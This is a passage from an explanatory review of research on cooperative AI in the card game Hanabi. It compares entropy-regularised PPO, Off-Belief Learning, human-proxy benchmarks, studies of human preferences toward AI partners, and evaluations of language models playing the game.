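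In the cat-and-dog game, agents trained with coefficients from 8.1 to 8.5 revealed the animal and scored 7 with every partner from these runs. With coefficients from 7.5 to 7.9, Bob still had a private interpretation of the light, but this did no harm because Alice always revealed the animal.

### What happened in Hanabi

Forkel and colleagues applied this to independent PPO, the standard method that did so well in self-play. They first trained two-player agents with ten values of α between 0.01 and 0.10. Cross-play was best at 0.05, and they trained new agents with that value to avoid reporting results from a lucky set. They used 0.08 for five players. They also tested a network that processes public and private information separately, with memory only for the public part, as in Off-Belief Learning.

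All agents took their most probable action during testing. Each cell gives the self-play score followed by the cross-play score.

| Players | α = 0.01 | Higher α | Higher α, separate public memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.48 / 24.45 | 24.49 / 24.46 |
| 3 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.48 / 24.28 | 24.66 / 24.55 |
| 4 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.34 / 24.10 | 24.55 / 24.30 |
| 5 | 24.09 / 0.32 | 23.32 / 21.27 | 23.73 / 23.59 |

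With two players, the higher coefficient closed a 9-point gap between self-play and cross-play scores and lowered the self-play score by 0.03 points. With four players, it raised the cross-play score from almost zero to 24.10. The five-player agents with the ordinary network still had a gap of about 2 points, so their coefficient was probably a little below the threshold. Separate public memory reduced that gap to 0.14 points.

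The high-entropy agents still use conventions. With two players, they score 3.5 points more than level 1 of Off-Belief Learning, which uses hardly any conventions and scores about 21. Their training runs must have settled on largely the same ways of interpreting actions.

Randomness probably helps to select these conventions. Exploration causes both players to make frequent mistakes, which makes rare signals unreliable. An arbitrary code has to keep working despite those mistakes, so hints that already help through their literal content have an advantage.

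Agents without memory, whose networks saw only the current observation, needed a much higher coefficient to become compatible. Forkel and colleagues suggest that these agents have trouble working out what a partner means and so depend on very specialised conventions.

#### Comparison with Off-Belief Learning

The researchers also built their own PPO version of Off-Belief Learning, which beat the original. With two players, it reached 24.30 in cross-play at level 6, the same as the best off-team agents and 0.15 below high-entropy PPO. With three players, its level 4 agents reached 24.47, between high-entropy PPO's scores of 24.28 with the ordinary network and 24.55 with separate public memory. The researchers did not train Off-Belief agents for larger teams because it would have taken too much computing.

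High-entropy training and Off-Belief Learning have close scores, but high-entropy training is simpler and faster. It needs no belief network, imagined games or series of levels. Six levels of two-player Off-Belief Learning took more than 240 hours, compared with more than 40 hours for a PPO run.

#### Other settings matter as well

A high entropy coefficient was not enough. PPO evaluates an action using both the rewards that follow and the network's prediction of future rewards. A setting called λ controls the balance. At 0, PPO relies heavily on the prediction, and at 1 it relies on the actual rewards. Forkel and colleagues used 0.9 in their main experiments. The table shows their two-player results for different values of λ, with α fixed at 0.05.

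| λ | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.45 | 20.09 |
| 0.5 | 24.43 | 7.94 |
| 0.8 | 24.51 | 16.18 |
| 0.9 | 24.47 | 24.48 |
| 0.95 | 24.31 | 24.23 |
| 1 | 14.96 | 14.96 |

A prediction network may, by chance, value one colour more than another, and this error can push the agents towards a private convention. Using only actual rewards (λ = 1) avoids the error but makes the learning signal much noisier, and the resulting agents were compatible but weak.

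The size of the two-player improvement is also uncertain. In the same set of experiments, agents with α = 0.01 and λ = 0.9 averaged 22.78 in cross-play, far above the 15.45 in the main comparison. Each figure comes from only four training runs, and low-entropy agents sometimes learn matching conventions by chance. The gain from the higher entropy coefficient is about 1.7 points if measured from 22.78, rather than 9. The results for three to five players are more convincing, because low-entropy agents scored only 0.3 to 3.6 in cross-play in those games.

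### Where high entropy fails

The method can find a compatible policy that isn't the best one. In the cat-and-dog game, suppose revealing loses 8 points instead of 3. Revealing is still the best plan for strangers, since it earns 10 − 8 = 2 points and ending the game earns only 1. But high-entropy agents learn to end the game.

This happens because Alice has to plan for a Bob who often acts at random. At α = 8.3, the equation for π implies that he names the right animal only about 70% of the time after seeing it, so his turn is worth about 6.6 points on average. If revealing the animal deducts 3 points, Alice still gains 3.6 on average. If it deducts 8, she loses 1.4. In that case she would prefer revealing only if α were below about 4, but at that level the agents still form private codes. Removing the randomness after training doesn't help, because ending the game has already become her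 most probable action.

In another example from Forkel and colleagues, two players score 3 if they both pick A or both pick B, 2 if they both pick C, and nothing otherwise. Strangers should pick C. But with a nearly random partner, A and B are worth about 1 point each and C about two thirds of a point. The agents therefore favour A and B equally and match only half the time, for an average of 1.5. The ten-lever game from the previous section has the same structure. A nearly random partner makes each 1-point lever look slightly better than the 0.9 lever, so high-entropy agents should fail at this game, although Other-Play succeeds.

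The problem also occurs outside toy examples. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when α was so high that the agents could no longer learn to coordinate. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, by contrast, cross-play in some kitchens kept improving up to α = 0.50, although earlier studies had used at most 0.1.

### Were specialised algorithms necessary?

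Much of the research on zero-shot coordination began because standard methods did very poorly in cross-play. In two-player Hanabi, those poor results now look like a weak argument for special algorithms, because a standard method with different settings matches or beats all of them. For example, the learned relabellings in *Expected Return Symmetries* improved on a PPO baseline that could have been much stronger.

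Researchers missed this partly because they usually tune agents using only self-play scores. With three or more players, the low coefficient gives the highest self-play scores but makes agents incompatible. Forkel and colleagues recommend measuring cross-play during tuning and trying a far wider range of coefficients.

Specialised methods still have uses that a cross-play average does not capture. Off-Belief Learning lets researchers choose how much an agent reads into its partner's actions. Its uniqueness theorem holds at any positive temperature, so its agents do not have to act almost at random in training. In the cat-and-dog game, a level 1 agent with a low temperature would reveal the animal even if doing so reduced the reward by 8, because it expects Bob to name what he sees. Other-Play solves the lever game. High-entropy PPO clearly does not solve Yokai, though neither Off-Belief Learning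 nor Other-Play has been shown to solve it here.

Earlier work had suggested that entropy mattered. Cui and colleagues had used it to explain why synchronous training worked. Forkel and colleagues also mention a study of smaller versions of Hanabi, with three or four colours, in which raising the entropy coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 improved cross-play. The researchers suspected that the effect came from the smaller game or from their agents' lack of memory, and did not pursue it.

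## How well do Hanabi agents play with people?

An agent that plays well with other programs may still confuse a person. In the small trial described earlier, people scored much lower with a self-play agent than with an Other-Play agent. Other experiments have also asked people what they thought of their partners, and these opinions often do not match the scores. Because experiments with people are slow, researchers have trained human proxies, which are agents that learn from records of human games and stand in for people.

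### Hints that tell a person what to do

In *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*, Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba (2017) based a program on the philosopher H. P. Grice's rules that remarks in conversation should be relevant and unambiguous. They took this to mean that a Hanabi hint should concern cards the partner can act on now.

They started from an older program, Outer. It plays a card it knows will fit. If it has none, it discards a card it knows is useless, and if it has none of those either, it gives a hint. Some of its hints only add to the partner's knowledge. If Ben has four red cards and none of them is playable, naming red tells him a lot, but a person would probably conclude that he should play one of them.

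The new program, Intentional, chooses its hints in three steps:

1. It decides what it wants the person to do with each card: play it, discard it, keep it, or discard it if necessary.
2. It predicts how the person would react to each legal hint. It assumes that people act only on the cards a hint points to. They play such a card if it could fit, and otherwise discard it if it could be one the team can spare.
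3. It rejects any hint that would make the person play a wrong card or discard one that the team wants. It scores the rest, with 3 points for each correct play, 2 for discarding a useless card and 1 for discarding a card that has another copy, and gives the hint with the highest total.

In the opening example, Ben held a red 1, a green 4, a yellow 1, a blue 2 and a white 3, and there were no stacks. Naming his 1s would lead to two correct plays, for a total of 6. Naming red or yellow would score 3. Intentional rules out naming green, because Ben might play the green 4 in the hope that it is a 1. It would therefore name the 1s, as Ana did.

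A third program, Full, also uses these predictions to interpret the hints it receives. The researchers first paired the programs with one another for 10,000 games per combination:

| | With Outer | With Intentional | With Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 12.8 | 13.0 | 6.9 |
| Intentional | 13.0 | 12.6 | 14.6 |
| Full | 6.9 | 14.6 | 17.1 |

Intentional looks worse than Outer if judged only by self-play scores. Two copies of Intentional give each other hints that need interpretation, but each copy plays only cards that are certain to fit, so the hints are wasted.

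Researchers recruited 224 participants, mostly keen board game players, through social media and gaming forums. Each participant played a first game with a randomly chosen program on one of five decks, then filled in a survey. Participants could play more games afterwards with random programs and decks, and they played 1,211 games in all. The researchers used lenient scoring.

In the first games, people scored higher with Intentional than with Outer (p < 0.0001) or Full (p = 0.03). Full's most common scores were slightly higher than Intentional's, but many of its games went badly, so its advantage over Outer was uncertain (p = 0.07). Over all games, Full was clearly ahead of Outer and no longer significantly behind Intentional. People's scores with Outer fell in the later games. Eger and colleagues suggest that participants had learned to expect purposeful hints, which Outer does not give.

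Unlike the first games, the later ones come disproportionately from a few frequent players, so they are weaker evidence about the average player. In the larger set of 2,040 recorded games that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, the median participant played only two games, and two people accounted for more than half of the human plays.

*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that people averaged 15 points when playing with intentional agents, the best result for a rule-based partner at that time, and that pairs of people on Hanab Live averaged 17. A later version of the intentional agents also used the timing of the person's moves, which is information that programs don't have when they play together.

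Liang and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2019 with an agent that used implicature, the meaning a listener infers from a speaker's choice of what to say. Fukushima and colleagues report that, in 246 completed surveys, 41% of the people who played with this agent thought their partner was human, compared with 24% for a baseline that chose hints by an entropy measure. This was the only significant difference in the surveys. Teams with the implicature agent averaged about 15 points, similar to teams with Intentional, so seeming human did not obviously raise scores.

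### A learned partner that people disliked

In 2021, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared a rule-based partner with a learned one. They expected people to score higher with the learned agent and to like it better for that reason.

The learned agent was the version of Other-Play with the extra prediction task, which had averaged about 22 points when playing with separately trained copies of itself. The rule-based agent was SmartBot. Twenty-nine people played three games with each agent, and nobody knew which was which. Half started with one agent and half with the other. After each game, they rated statements about the agent and the team, and at the end they compared the two agents.

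The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people's opinions of the agents did. On average, people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and felt better understood by it. They also thought it was more reliable, played better and understood the game better. Only the question about mental workload produced no clear preference.

Some people disliked the learned agent, Other-Play, even though they scored far higher with it. Three participants scored 24 in at least one game with Other-Play, and all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

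The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower for teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding than the other ten did. The two groups rated SmartBot about equally.

The experiment had only 29 participants and their scores varied widely, so it could have missed a real difference of a few points. Each game also used a different deck, which added noise. And people's dislike of one agent doesn't mean they dislike learned partners in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents with 241 participants. Three were Off-Belief Learning agents, from levels 1, 2 and 4, and they received some of the highest ratings for teamwork. These agents start from the literal content of hints, which a stranger can follow, so the problem in 2021 was probably Other-Play's habits rather than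 learning itself.

### Why score and preference come apart

Players notice individual moves, which a game's total score doesn't show. One participant in the 2021 experiment complained about the Other-Play agent: "I gave him information and he just throws it away". The agent may have read the hint as an instruction to discard, as some Other-Play agents do. The person sees only a wasted token and a lost card, and has less reason to plan the next hint carefully. Some participants gave up on cooperating and then reported a low mental workload, which would look like a good result without their comments.

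The score also depends on the deck and on how well the person plays. In the 2021 data, people's ratings of how well the team was playing rose slightly with the score (a correlation of about 0.28), but their ratings of how well the agent was playing did not rise significantly. Siu and colleagues likewise found that the final score only weakly predicted which agents people preferred. Some measures that don't require human players predicted people's preferences better, including how varied an agent's actions were.

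Experts may have been harsher than beginners because they rely more on recognising familiar situations and expect more specific behaviour from a partner. An experienced player who points to a new card expects a particular response and plans the following turns around it. This knowledge is useless with a partner that responds unpredictably.

In Eger and colleagues' survey, people who thought a program acted intentionally tended to enjoy playing with it more (a rank correlation of 0.45, where 1 would be perfect agreement) and to think it was more skilled (0.52). These correlations do not show which opinion came first, since people who enjoyed a game may have rated everything more generously. Comparing people whose games had similar scores partly avoids this problem. Among people who scored 13 to 18 points, 10 of 14 who played with Full rated their enjoyment at least 3 out of 5, compared with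 7 of 33 who played with Intentional. The groups are small and the difference is only suggestive (p = 0.08).

To measure such opinions more systematically, Attig, Wollstadt and colleagues (2024) developed questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems and whether a person feels part of a team with it. Their pilot study compared a rule-based agent with a learned one.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes a Hanabi experiment with 94 participants, who each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers and two with a Rainbow agent. Neither the 2017 nor the 2021 experiment had people play with a human partner for comparison. The Rainbow agent learned the game by playing with Piers, so the two agents may be more alike than SmartBot and Other-Play were.

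### Learning from records of human play

If agents fail because they do not know people's habits, they could learn those habits from people. But self-play takes millions of games, and *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* points out that an AI rarely has that much access to human players. The main substitute is records of games people have already played.

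#### Why imitation breaks down

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to use records of human games. A neural network receives everything a player had seen up to some turn and learns to predict the player's next move. The resulting policy, called a clone, imitates people and is trained without scores or rewards.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues trained clones of human players for the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, using 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from Hanab Live. The two-player games averaged 23.09 points and the three-player games 22.94. All the players followed the H-Group's conventions, though players at different levels used different parts of the system.

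The clones predicted a person's exact move about two thirds of the time in two-player games and half the time in three-player games, but they were unreliable over whole games. Two-player clones averaged about 19 points with copies of themselves and scored 0 in 11–18% of games. Three-player clones averaged about 5 to 7 points and scored 0 in 66–76% of games.

This happens because a clone only learns what people do in positions that people reach. If it makes a move that an experienced player would never make, its partner, another clone, faces a position that is rare in the records. The partner's next move is then more likely to be strange, and the mistakes build up over a game of about 65 turns. The records also contain few examples of recovery from such mistakes. The lowest score in the two-player data is 1, and the benchmark scores a lost game as 0, so the data apparently include no games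 that ended with a third misplay.

#### Staying close to the clone

Reinforcement learning can repair these weaknesses, because the agent practises in the positions that it actually reaches. But practice with its own copies may also replace the human conventions with private ones. The researchers therefore started from the clone and added a penalty for departing from it. Training minimises

(1 − λ) · L + λ · D(clone, agent).

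L is the usual PPO loss, which falls as the agent learns to score more. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the agent's action probabilities differ from the clone's:

D = Σ π_clone(*a*) log [π_clone(*a*) / π_agent(*a*)].

Suppose the clone would hint 80% of the time and discard 20%. If the agent does each half the time, the penalty is 0.19. If it hints only 1% of the time, the penalty is 3.19. The agent can therefore change its preferences among moves that people make, but the penalty is large if it almost never makes a common one.

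The researchers tested how much the penalty matters by training eight two-player agents from one clone, using different values of λ. The clone averaged 19.53 points when paired with a copy of itself. The table shows five of the agents' results from 5,000 self-play games and how often each agent predicted a person's move in games it had not seen.

| λ | Perfect games | Games scoring 0 | Human moves predicted |
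|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 0% | 32.7% |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 0% | 43.3% |
| 0.13 | 32.0% | 0% | 60.5% |
| 0.20 | 36.4% | 0% | 63.4% |
| 0.70 | 23.3% | 2.3% | 66.8% |

Without the penalty, the agent played consistently but no longer like a person. Agents with the penalty's weight, λ, set to 0 or 0.01 scored higher with copies of themselves than the clone did with its own copy, but when paired with the clone, they scored well below the clone's own average. With a very large penalty, the agent kept some of the clone's failures as well as its conventions. The agent with λ = 0.13 had the highest average, 23.42 points.

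Hu, Wu and colleagues had used a similar penalty in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022). They first improved a cloned policy with a search that stays close to it, to better model human players of different skill levels. They then trained a partner for this model, again with a penalty for unusual play, and also let it search during games. In tests with a varied group of people, the agent was a better partner than human experts were. But the human data and proxies from this line of work are still not public, so other groups have not been able to build on them directly.

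In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) replaced the clone with a language model. A person writes an instruction about how the agent should play, and the language model converts it into probabilities for the possible actions. Training then rewards the agent for scoring points while staying close to those probabilities. This method needs no records of human games, and the human partner can learn what to expect from the instruction. In Hu and Sadigh's Hanabi tests, people coordinated better with the agent when they knew the instruction.

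### A benchmark with human proxies

The challenge's human proxies are clones that went through this second stage of training, with λ between 0.1 and 0.3. Two play two-player games and two play three-player games.

| | First two-player proxy | Second two-player proxy | First three-player proxy | Second three-player proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play average | 22.55 | 22.97 | 20.88 | 21.21 |
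| Gain over its clone | 3.0 | 4.0 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Games scoring 0, clone | 11.4% | 17.7% | 75.8% | 66.0% |
| Games scoring 0, proxy | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

#### Do the proxies play like people?

In one test, the researchers paired the proxies with clones, and the teams usually either played very well or scored 0. Agents trained without a penalty did badly in the same test, so the high scores suggest that the proxies had kept the conventions the clones learned from people.

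The two-player proxies predicted 63% of people's moves in unseen games, 3 to 8 percentage points less than their clones did. The person's move was among the proxy's top two choices 82% of the time. The three-player proxies' top choice matched the person's move only about 44% of the time, but players often have several reasonable moves available.

The proxies closely matched the human records on two broad measures of style. In two-player games, people knew 44% of the colours and ranks of the cards they played, and the proxies knew 43–44%. People gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they had a token, and the proxies did so on 45–48%. Agents with different conventions could match these averages, so the match is weaker evidence than the predictions.

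The researchers also checked every move of one proxy game and found that 88% followed the H-Group's conventions. Many of the errors resembled human mistakes, such as applying a convention when a different one should take priority. However, one proxy had a playable blue 3 and failed to play it on three turns, although its partner had given a hint about it.

The two-player proxies score about as well as the people in the data. The three-player proxies score roughly two points less, so they imitate strong human teams less well.

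#### How the challenge works

The researchers released 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games and kept the rest private, so the challenge partly tests how much an agent can learn from a small amount of human data. The proxies are private too. Developers who want to test an agent must register the experiment in advance, and then get 1,000 games for each team size through an online service. In three-player games, the agent may fill one seat or two. These limits keep developers from training their agents against the proxies used to test them.

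In an optional second part, the agent predicts people's moves in unseen games. The score is cross-entropy, which is low if the agent gave high probabilities to the moves people made.

#### The first results

The next table shows the researchers' own entries under strict scoring, with the mean followed by the median.

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 / 22 | not tested |
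| Best response to a clone | 19.41 / 20 | 11.89 / 12 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 / 16 | 11.55 / 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 / 19 | 12.87 / 18 |
| Clone improved with a penalty | 12.76 / 15 | 14.03 / 16 |
| Self-play with PPO | 10.16 / 14 | 6.34 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions | 9.91 / 0 | 14.62 / 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 / 0 | 14.38 / 18 |
| Clone | 2.12 / 0 | 3.31 / 0 |
| *Human proxies* | 22.76 / 23 | 20.86 / 21 |
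| *Best response to a clone of all the data* | 22.59 / 23 | 18.80 / 19 |

A best response to a clone is an agent that trains with the clone as its partner. It starts by playing with copies of itself and gradually switches to the clone. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a population of self-play partners, here 36 agents, each saved at four stages of training. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, received the game state in words and, in one version, a description of the H-Group's conventions. The last two rows are reference points, and the limit on human data does not apply to them.

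Off-Belief Learning came within 1.7 points of the proxies' own average without using any human games. This fits the high ratings that people gave such agents in the 2025 experiment. The best response to a clone scored 1.6 points lower than Off-Belief Learning with the small dataset, but reached 22.59 with all the data. More human data therefore seems to help a great deal, although this comparison favours the larger dataset because the researchers also trained the proxies on it.

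Agents that predicted people's moves well did not necessarily play well with them. Among the agents limited to the released games, the two-player clone was the best predictor, with a cross-entropy of 0.86, but had the lowest score. The best response to this clone predicted people much less accurately, with a cross-entropy of 10.82, but scored 17 points more. It had learned moves that suit a human-like partner, which need not be the moves a person would make.

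#### What the medians reveal

Other-Play's mean two-player score is 13.91, but its median is 19. At least half its games scored 19 or more, so the rest must have averaged less than 9. Its teams seem to have often played well and sometimes lost all their points after a third misplay.

DeepSeek-R1 with conventions is a more extreme case. Its two-player median is 0, so at least half its games scored nothing, and the others must have averaged nearly 20 for the mean to reach 9.91. The model could evidently cooperate with the proxies for long stretches, but it misplayed too often to finish most games.

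#### Why the order changes with three players

With three players, DeepSeek-R1 has the highest mean. The best response to a clone falls to fourth place if the two versions of DeepSeek-R1 count as one entry, or fifth if they count separately. Off-Belief Learning is missing because the researchers had no trained three-player version.

The poor quality of the clones may be part of the explanation. Three-player clones lose most of their games even when trained on all the data, so an agent that trains with one gets little practice in finishing a game. A newcomer may also matter less in a larger team. If it fills one of three seats, the two proxies still understand each other, whereas in a two-player game every hint passes between the newcomer and a proxy. The published averages combine teams with one and two newcomers, so they don't show how much each effect contributes.

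The conventions in the prompt raised DeepSeek-R1's two-player mean by 4.5 points but its three-player mean by only 0.2. The model played only 100 games in each condition because of the cost. If half its games score 0 and half score 20, the standard error of its average is about 1 point. The two-player improvement is probably real, but DeepSeek-R1's three-player lead of 0.6 points over the improved clone is too small to distinguish from chance.

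The results of the other entries are also weak evidence about their methods as a whole. The Other-Play and PPO agents had no memory, although memory had helped a lot in earlier work. The researchers trained only one PPO agent and one fictitious co-play agent, so luck in training may have affected those results. These first entries also did not include PPO with memory and a high entropy coefficient, which did very well in cross-play.

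#### Can proxies replace people?

The proxies make it easy to test every agent with the same partners for a thousand games. In the 2021 experiment, each session with a person took 1.5 to 2.5 hours and produced six games.

The most serious doubt is whether the proxies react to odd behaviour as people would. In the human records, both players know the H-Group's conventions, and the second stage of training pairs the proxies with copies of themselves. The proxies therefore never see in training how people respond to a partner who breaks the conventions, as an unfamiliar agent will. The researchers argue that the proxies can adjust because their networks retain information from the whole game and can detect an unexpected action. That is possible, but the tests of human likeness used games in which everyone shared the conventions, so they do not show whether the adjustment resembles a person's.

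People also change from one game to the next. In the 2021 experiment, participants scored higher in their second set of games than in their first (p = 0.009), and Eger and colleagues' participants seem to have learned what to expect from intentional partners. A proxy starts each game afresh, so it doesn't get used to a partner as people do, and it doesn't stop giving hints out of impatience.

Using one convention system narrows the test further. The researchers reply that the H-Group's rules are a collection of techniques that players mix in different ways, so the data contain varied styles. But a casual player may know none of these techniques, and could be confused by an agent that does well in the challenge by learning them. An agent that suits beginners might also score poorly with the proxies.

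The challenge also measures only scores, so an agent like the one people disliked in 2021 could rank highly. Dizdarević and colleagues call for experiments in which people play with both the proxies and other people, to compare the results and the experience.

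## How well do language models play Hanabi?

A language model can play Hanabi without any practice, whereas most of the learning agents described so far needed millions or billions of turns. A program describes the position in words, and the model replies with a move. The prompt can include the rules and a set of conventions, and the model's training text may also have contained advice about Hanabi. In tests from 2025, the best models averaged about 15 to 18 points under lenient scoring, which is less than specialised agents and experienced people score.

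A model's play also depends on what the prompt leaves out. When DeepSeek-R1 played with human proxies in the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, each prompt covered only the current position and the teammates' latest actions, because models often overlook facts in the middle of long prompts. The model therefore had no record of when earlier hints were given.

### Seventeen models and three prompts

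The largest study is *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, in which Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues tested 17 models in teams of two to five. Separate copies of one model filled all the seats. Each model played the same ten deals at each team size, under lenient scoring. The researchers compared three prompts, which they named after Sherlock Holmes, his brother and his friend:

- **Watson** gives the bare state of the game: the table, the partners' cards and what hints have directly told each player.
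- **Sherlock** adds deductions supplied by a program, which list what the hints have ruled out for each card. It also includes strategy advice and tells the model to calculate probabilities step by step.
- **Mycroft** removes the program's deductions. The model writes down what it thinks every player knows, and gets its own notes back on its next turn. It has to keep them accurate through a game that often lasts more than 60 turns, including when cards change position after a play or discard.

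With the bare prompt, o3 had the highest average scores with two to four players, up to 16.4 points with four. DeepSeek-R1 led with five players, at 14.8. With the program's deductions, o3 led with two players (17.6) and five (15.7), while Grok-3 mini led with three (18.0) and four (17.4). These are all reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Reasoning models generally scored above 13 with the bare prompt, while other models mostly scored below 10.

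The longer Sherlock prompt lowered the scores of every non-reasoning model except Mistral Medium 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score fell by 4.1 points and GPT-4.1's by 2.4. These models could follow a simple instruction such as "always play the safe move", but often made mistakes when they also had to calculate probabilities.

Even for reasoning models, the improvement may have come from something other than the deductions. Ramesh and colleagues had Grok-3 mini play one five-player deal ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 14.5 points with a prompt from an earlier benchmark, SPIN-Bench, and 15.4 when they deleted the deductions from that prompt. It averaged 16.1 with the Sherlock prompt, which includes the deductions and asks the model to use them. Differences of this size are uncertain with only one deal and ten games per prompt.

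The test setup can matter more than the choice of model. SPIN-Bench had reported a score of 6 points for DeepSeek-R1 with two players, but did not give the number of games. The same model averaged 14.2 points with the bare Watson prompt.

#### Where the models lose track

The researchers gave the Mycroft prompt to some of the strongest models. The table shows averages over all four team sizes.

| Model | Deductions supplied | Own record | Drop |
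|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.7 | 1.2 |
| Grok-3 mini | 17.0 | 14.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 12.3 | 3.7 |
| o4-mini | 15.0 | 11.3 | 3.7 |

To check the records directly, the researchers had o4-mini compare them with the game software's deductions in five deals of the five-player game. Grok-3 mini's records got an overall rating of 0.46 and o4-mini's got 0.25, where 1 is perfect. Both models did worst at carrying information forward from earlier turns, which includes moving notes to the right card after a play and marking new cards as unknown. The exact ratings deserve little weight because o4-mini was rating its own records as well as Grok-3 mini's, but the ratings and the scores both suggest that Grok-3 mini tracked the game better.

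#### Comparison with people and newer models

Ramesh and colleagues also collected the scores of 80,699 games that people had logged on BoardGameGeek, a board game website. The best models scored at about the level of the lowest quarter of these games. The comparison is rough, because people choose which games to log and may have talked more than the rules allow.

The tested models are also old by now. An earlier version of the study, *Are LLMs Generalist Hanabi Agents?*, reported tests of 17 models in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) at 146 on its index of general capability and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) at 155. Stronger models have followed, but there appear to be no published average scores in the full game for models from late 2026. Softmax runs an online league in which Claude plays all four seats and competitors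 submit prompts that describe their conventions, but its public table ranks entries by rating and does not show their average scores.

### Do different models play well together?

Ramesh and colleagues also tested mixed teams with one Grok-3 mini agent and one to four o4-mini agents, all using the Mycroft prompt. Teams of only o4-mini agents averaged 11.3 points, and teams of only Grok-3 mini agents averaged 14.9. Replacing one o4-mini agent with Grok-3 mini raised the average by about 1.7 points, to roughly 13.

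Grok-3 mini filled 32% of the seats on average, so if each model had contributed in proportion to its seats, the gain would have been about 1.2 points. The mixed teams gained at least that much and showed no sign of a penalty for playing with unfamiliar partners, unlike the self-play agents that scored almost zero with strangers.

The researchers conclude that cross-play improves smoothly with model strength, but they tested only one pair of models, which is not enough to establish that. They did not test teams with two or more Grok-3 mini agents, and they gave every agent the same detailed prompt, which independent developers would not normally share.

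The result may also be weak evidence of how well the models adapt to a partner. Models that score 11 to 15 points may use few conventions and so have few that could clash, much like level 1 Off-Belief Learning agents. If language models start using more conventions as they improve, mixed teams could do worse relative to teams of copies of the same model.

### Training a small model on Hanabi

Earlier attempts to train language models on Hanabi had modest results. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports that BERT and DistilBERT, two small models trained to pick a move, averaged about 10 points, and larger versions of BERT did no better. A version of GPT-2 that wrote out its move averaged about 4.5, although it was better at predicting the moves in the test data. LLaMA-7B, a larger model trained only lightly on a small dataset, also played poorly.

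Ramesh and colleagues released two datasets for this kind of training. HanabiLogs contains the prompts and replies from 1,520 games. HanabiRewards covers 560 games and includes a language model's rating, from −1 to 1, of every legal move. They used the datasets to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network).

Before training, the model made the basic mistake of treating its partner as able to see their own cards, which Hanabi players cannot do. In one opening position, the partner held a yellow 1 and a white 1. The model reasoned in writing that a hint about 1s would be redundant because the partner already knew about those cards, so it gave a hint about 3s instead.

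The researchers first trained the model to imitate o3 and Grok-3 mini. It began pointing out 1s at the start of the game, and its partner played them, but its average score rose by only about a point. In larger teams, it sometimes played overconfidently and lost all its lives early.

Reinforcement learning worked much better. For each position, the model produced 16 replies, and each earned the rating that o3 had given to the chosen move. Training then made the better-rated replies more likely. The final score of the game played no part in the reward. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* reports these averages before and after:

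| Prompt | Before | After | o4-mini, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductions supplied | 4.8 | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| Own record | 1.7 | 8.3 | 11.3 |

The trained model played only five deals at each team size. These differed from the deals o4-mini played, so that the trained model would not be tested on positions from its training data.

The paper also states that the trained model beat GPT-4.1, the best non-reasoning model, by 52%. That figure compares the two models' scores under the Sherlock prompt, which made GPT-4.1 worse. The advantage is about 17% over GPT-4.1's score with the bare prompt, which was about 10.5.

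The language model was trained on data from only 160 games. PPO agents that learned from scratch on 64,000 games per team size never averaged more than 8.8 points in any stretch of training. But the language model had already been pretrained on text and learned from o3's ratings, while the PPO agents learned only from the score. PPO agents trained on billions of turns reach more than 24 points.

#### Effects on other tasks

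The researchers then tested whether training on Hanabi had changed the model's performance elsewhere.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group guessing game, two sets of 200 games | 61.0% and 60.5% won | 73.0% and 71.5% won |
| Questions about events in long texts, longest version | 37.2% correct | 43.6% correct |
| Following detailed instructions | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 48.7% | 50.0% |

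In the guessing game, ten copies of the model each propose a number without seeing the others' proposals. They have 50 rounds to make their total match a hidden target, and they learn only whether the total is too high or too low. An improvement of 11 to 12 points over this many games is unlikely to be due to chance. The change in instruction following is well within the margin of error.

It is less clear that the model became more cooperative. As it learned to keep its own record, it also began writing longer reasoning, which could help in the guessing game and with long texts. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to train another copy the same way on a single-player task.

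### Conventions that models call natural

A full game of Hanabi mixes many difficulties, so Hayler and colleagues mainly used small games that isolate coordination problems. One was a version of the cat-and-dog game in which the safe plan of revealing the animal earns 5 points, compared with 7 in Forkel and colleagues' version.

In the failed game described earlier, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning of the light, but it still used "on" for the cat to avoid the penalty for the reveal. GPT-5.2 described the opposite meaning as the "natural convention" in its reasoning, which did not include the option of declining to guess.

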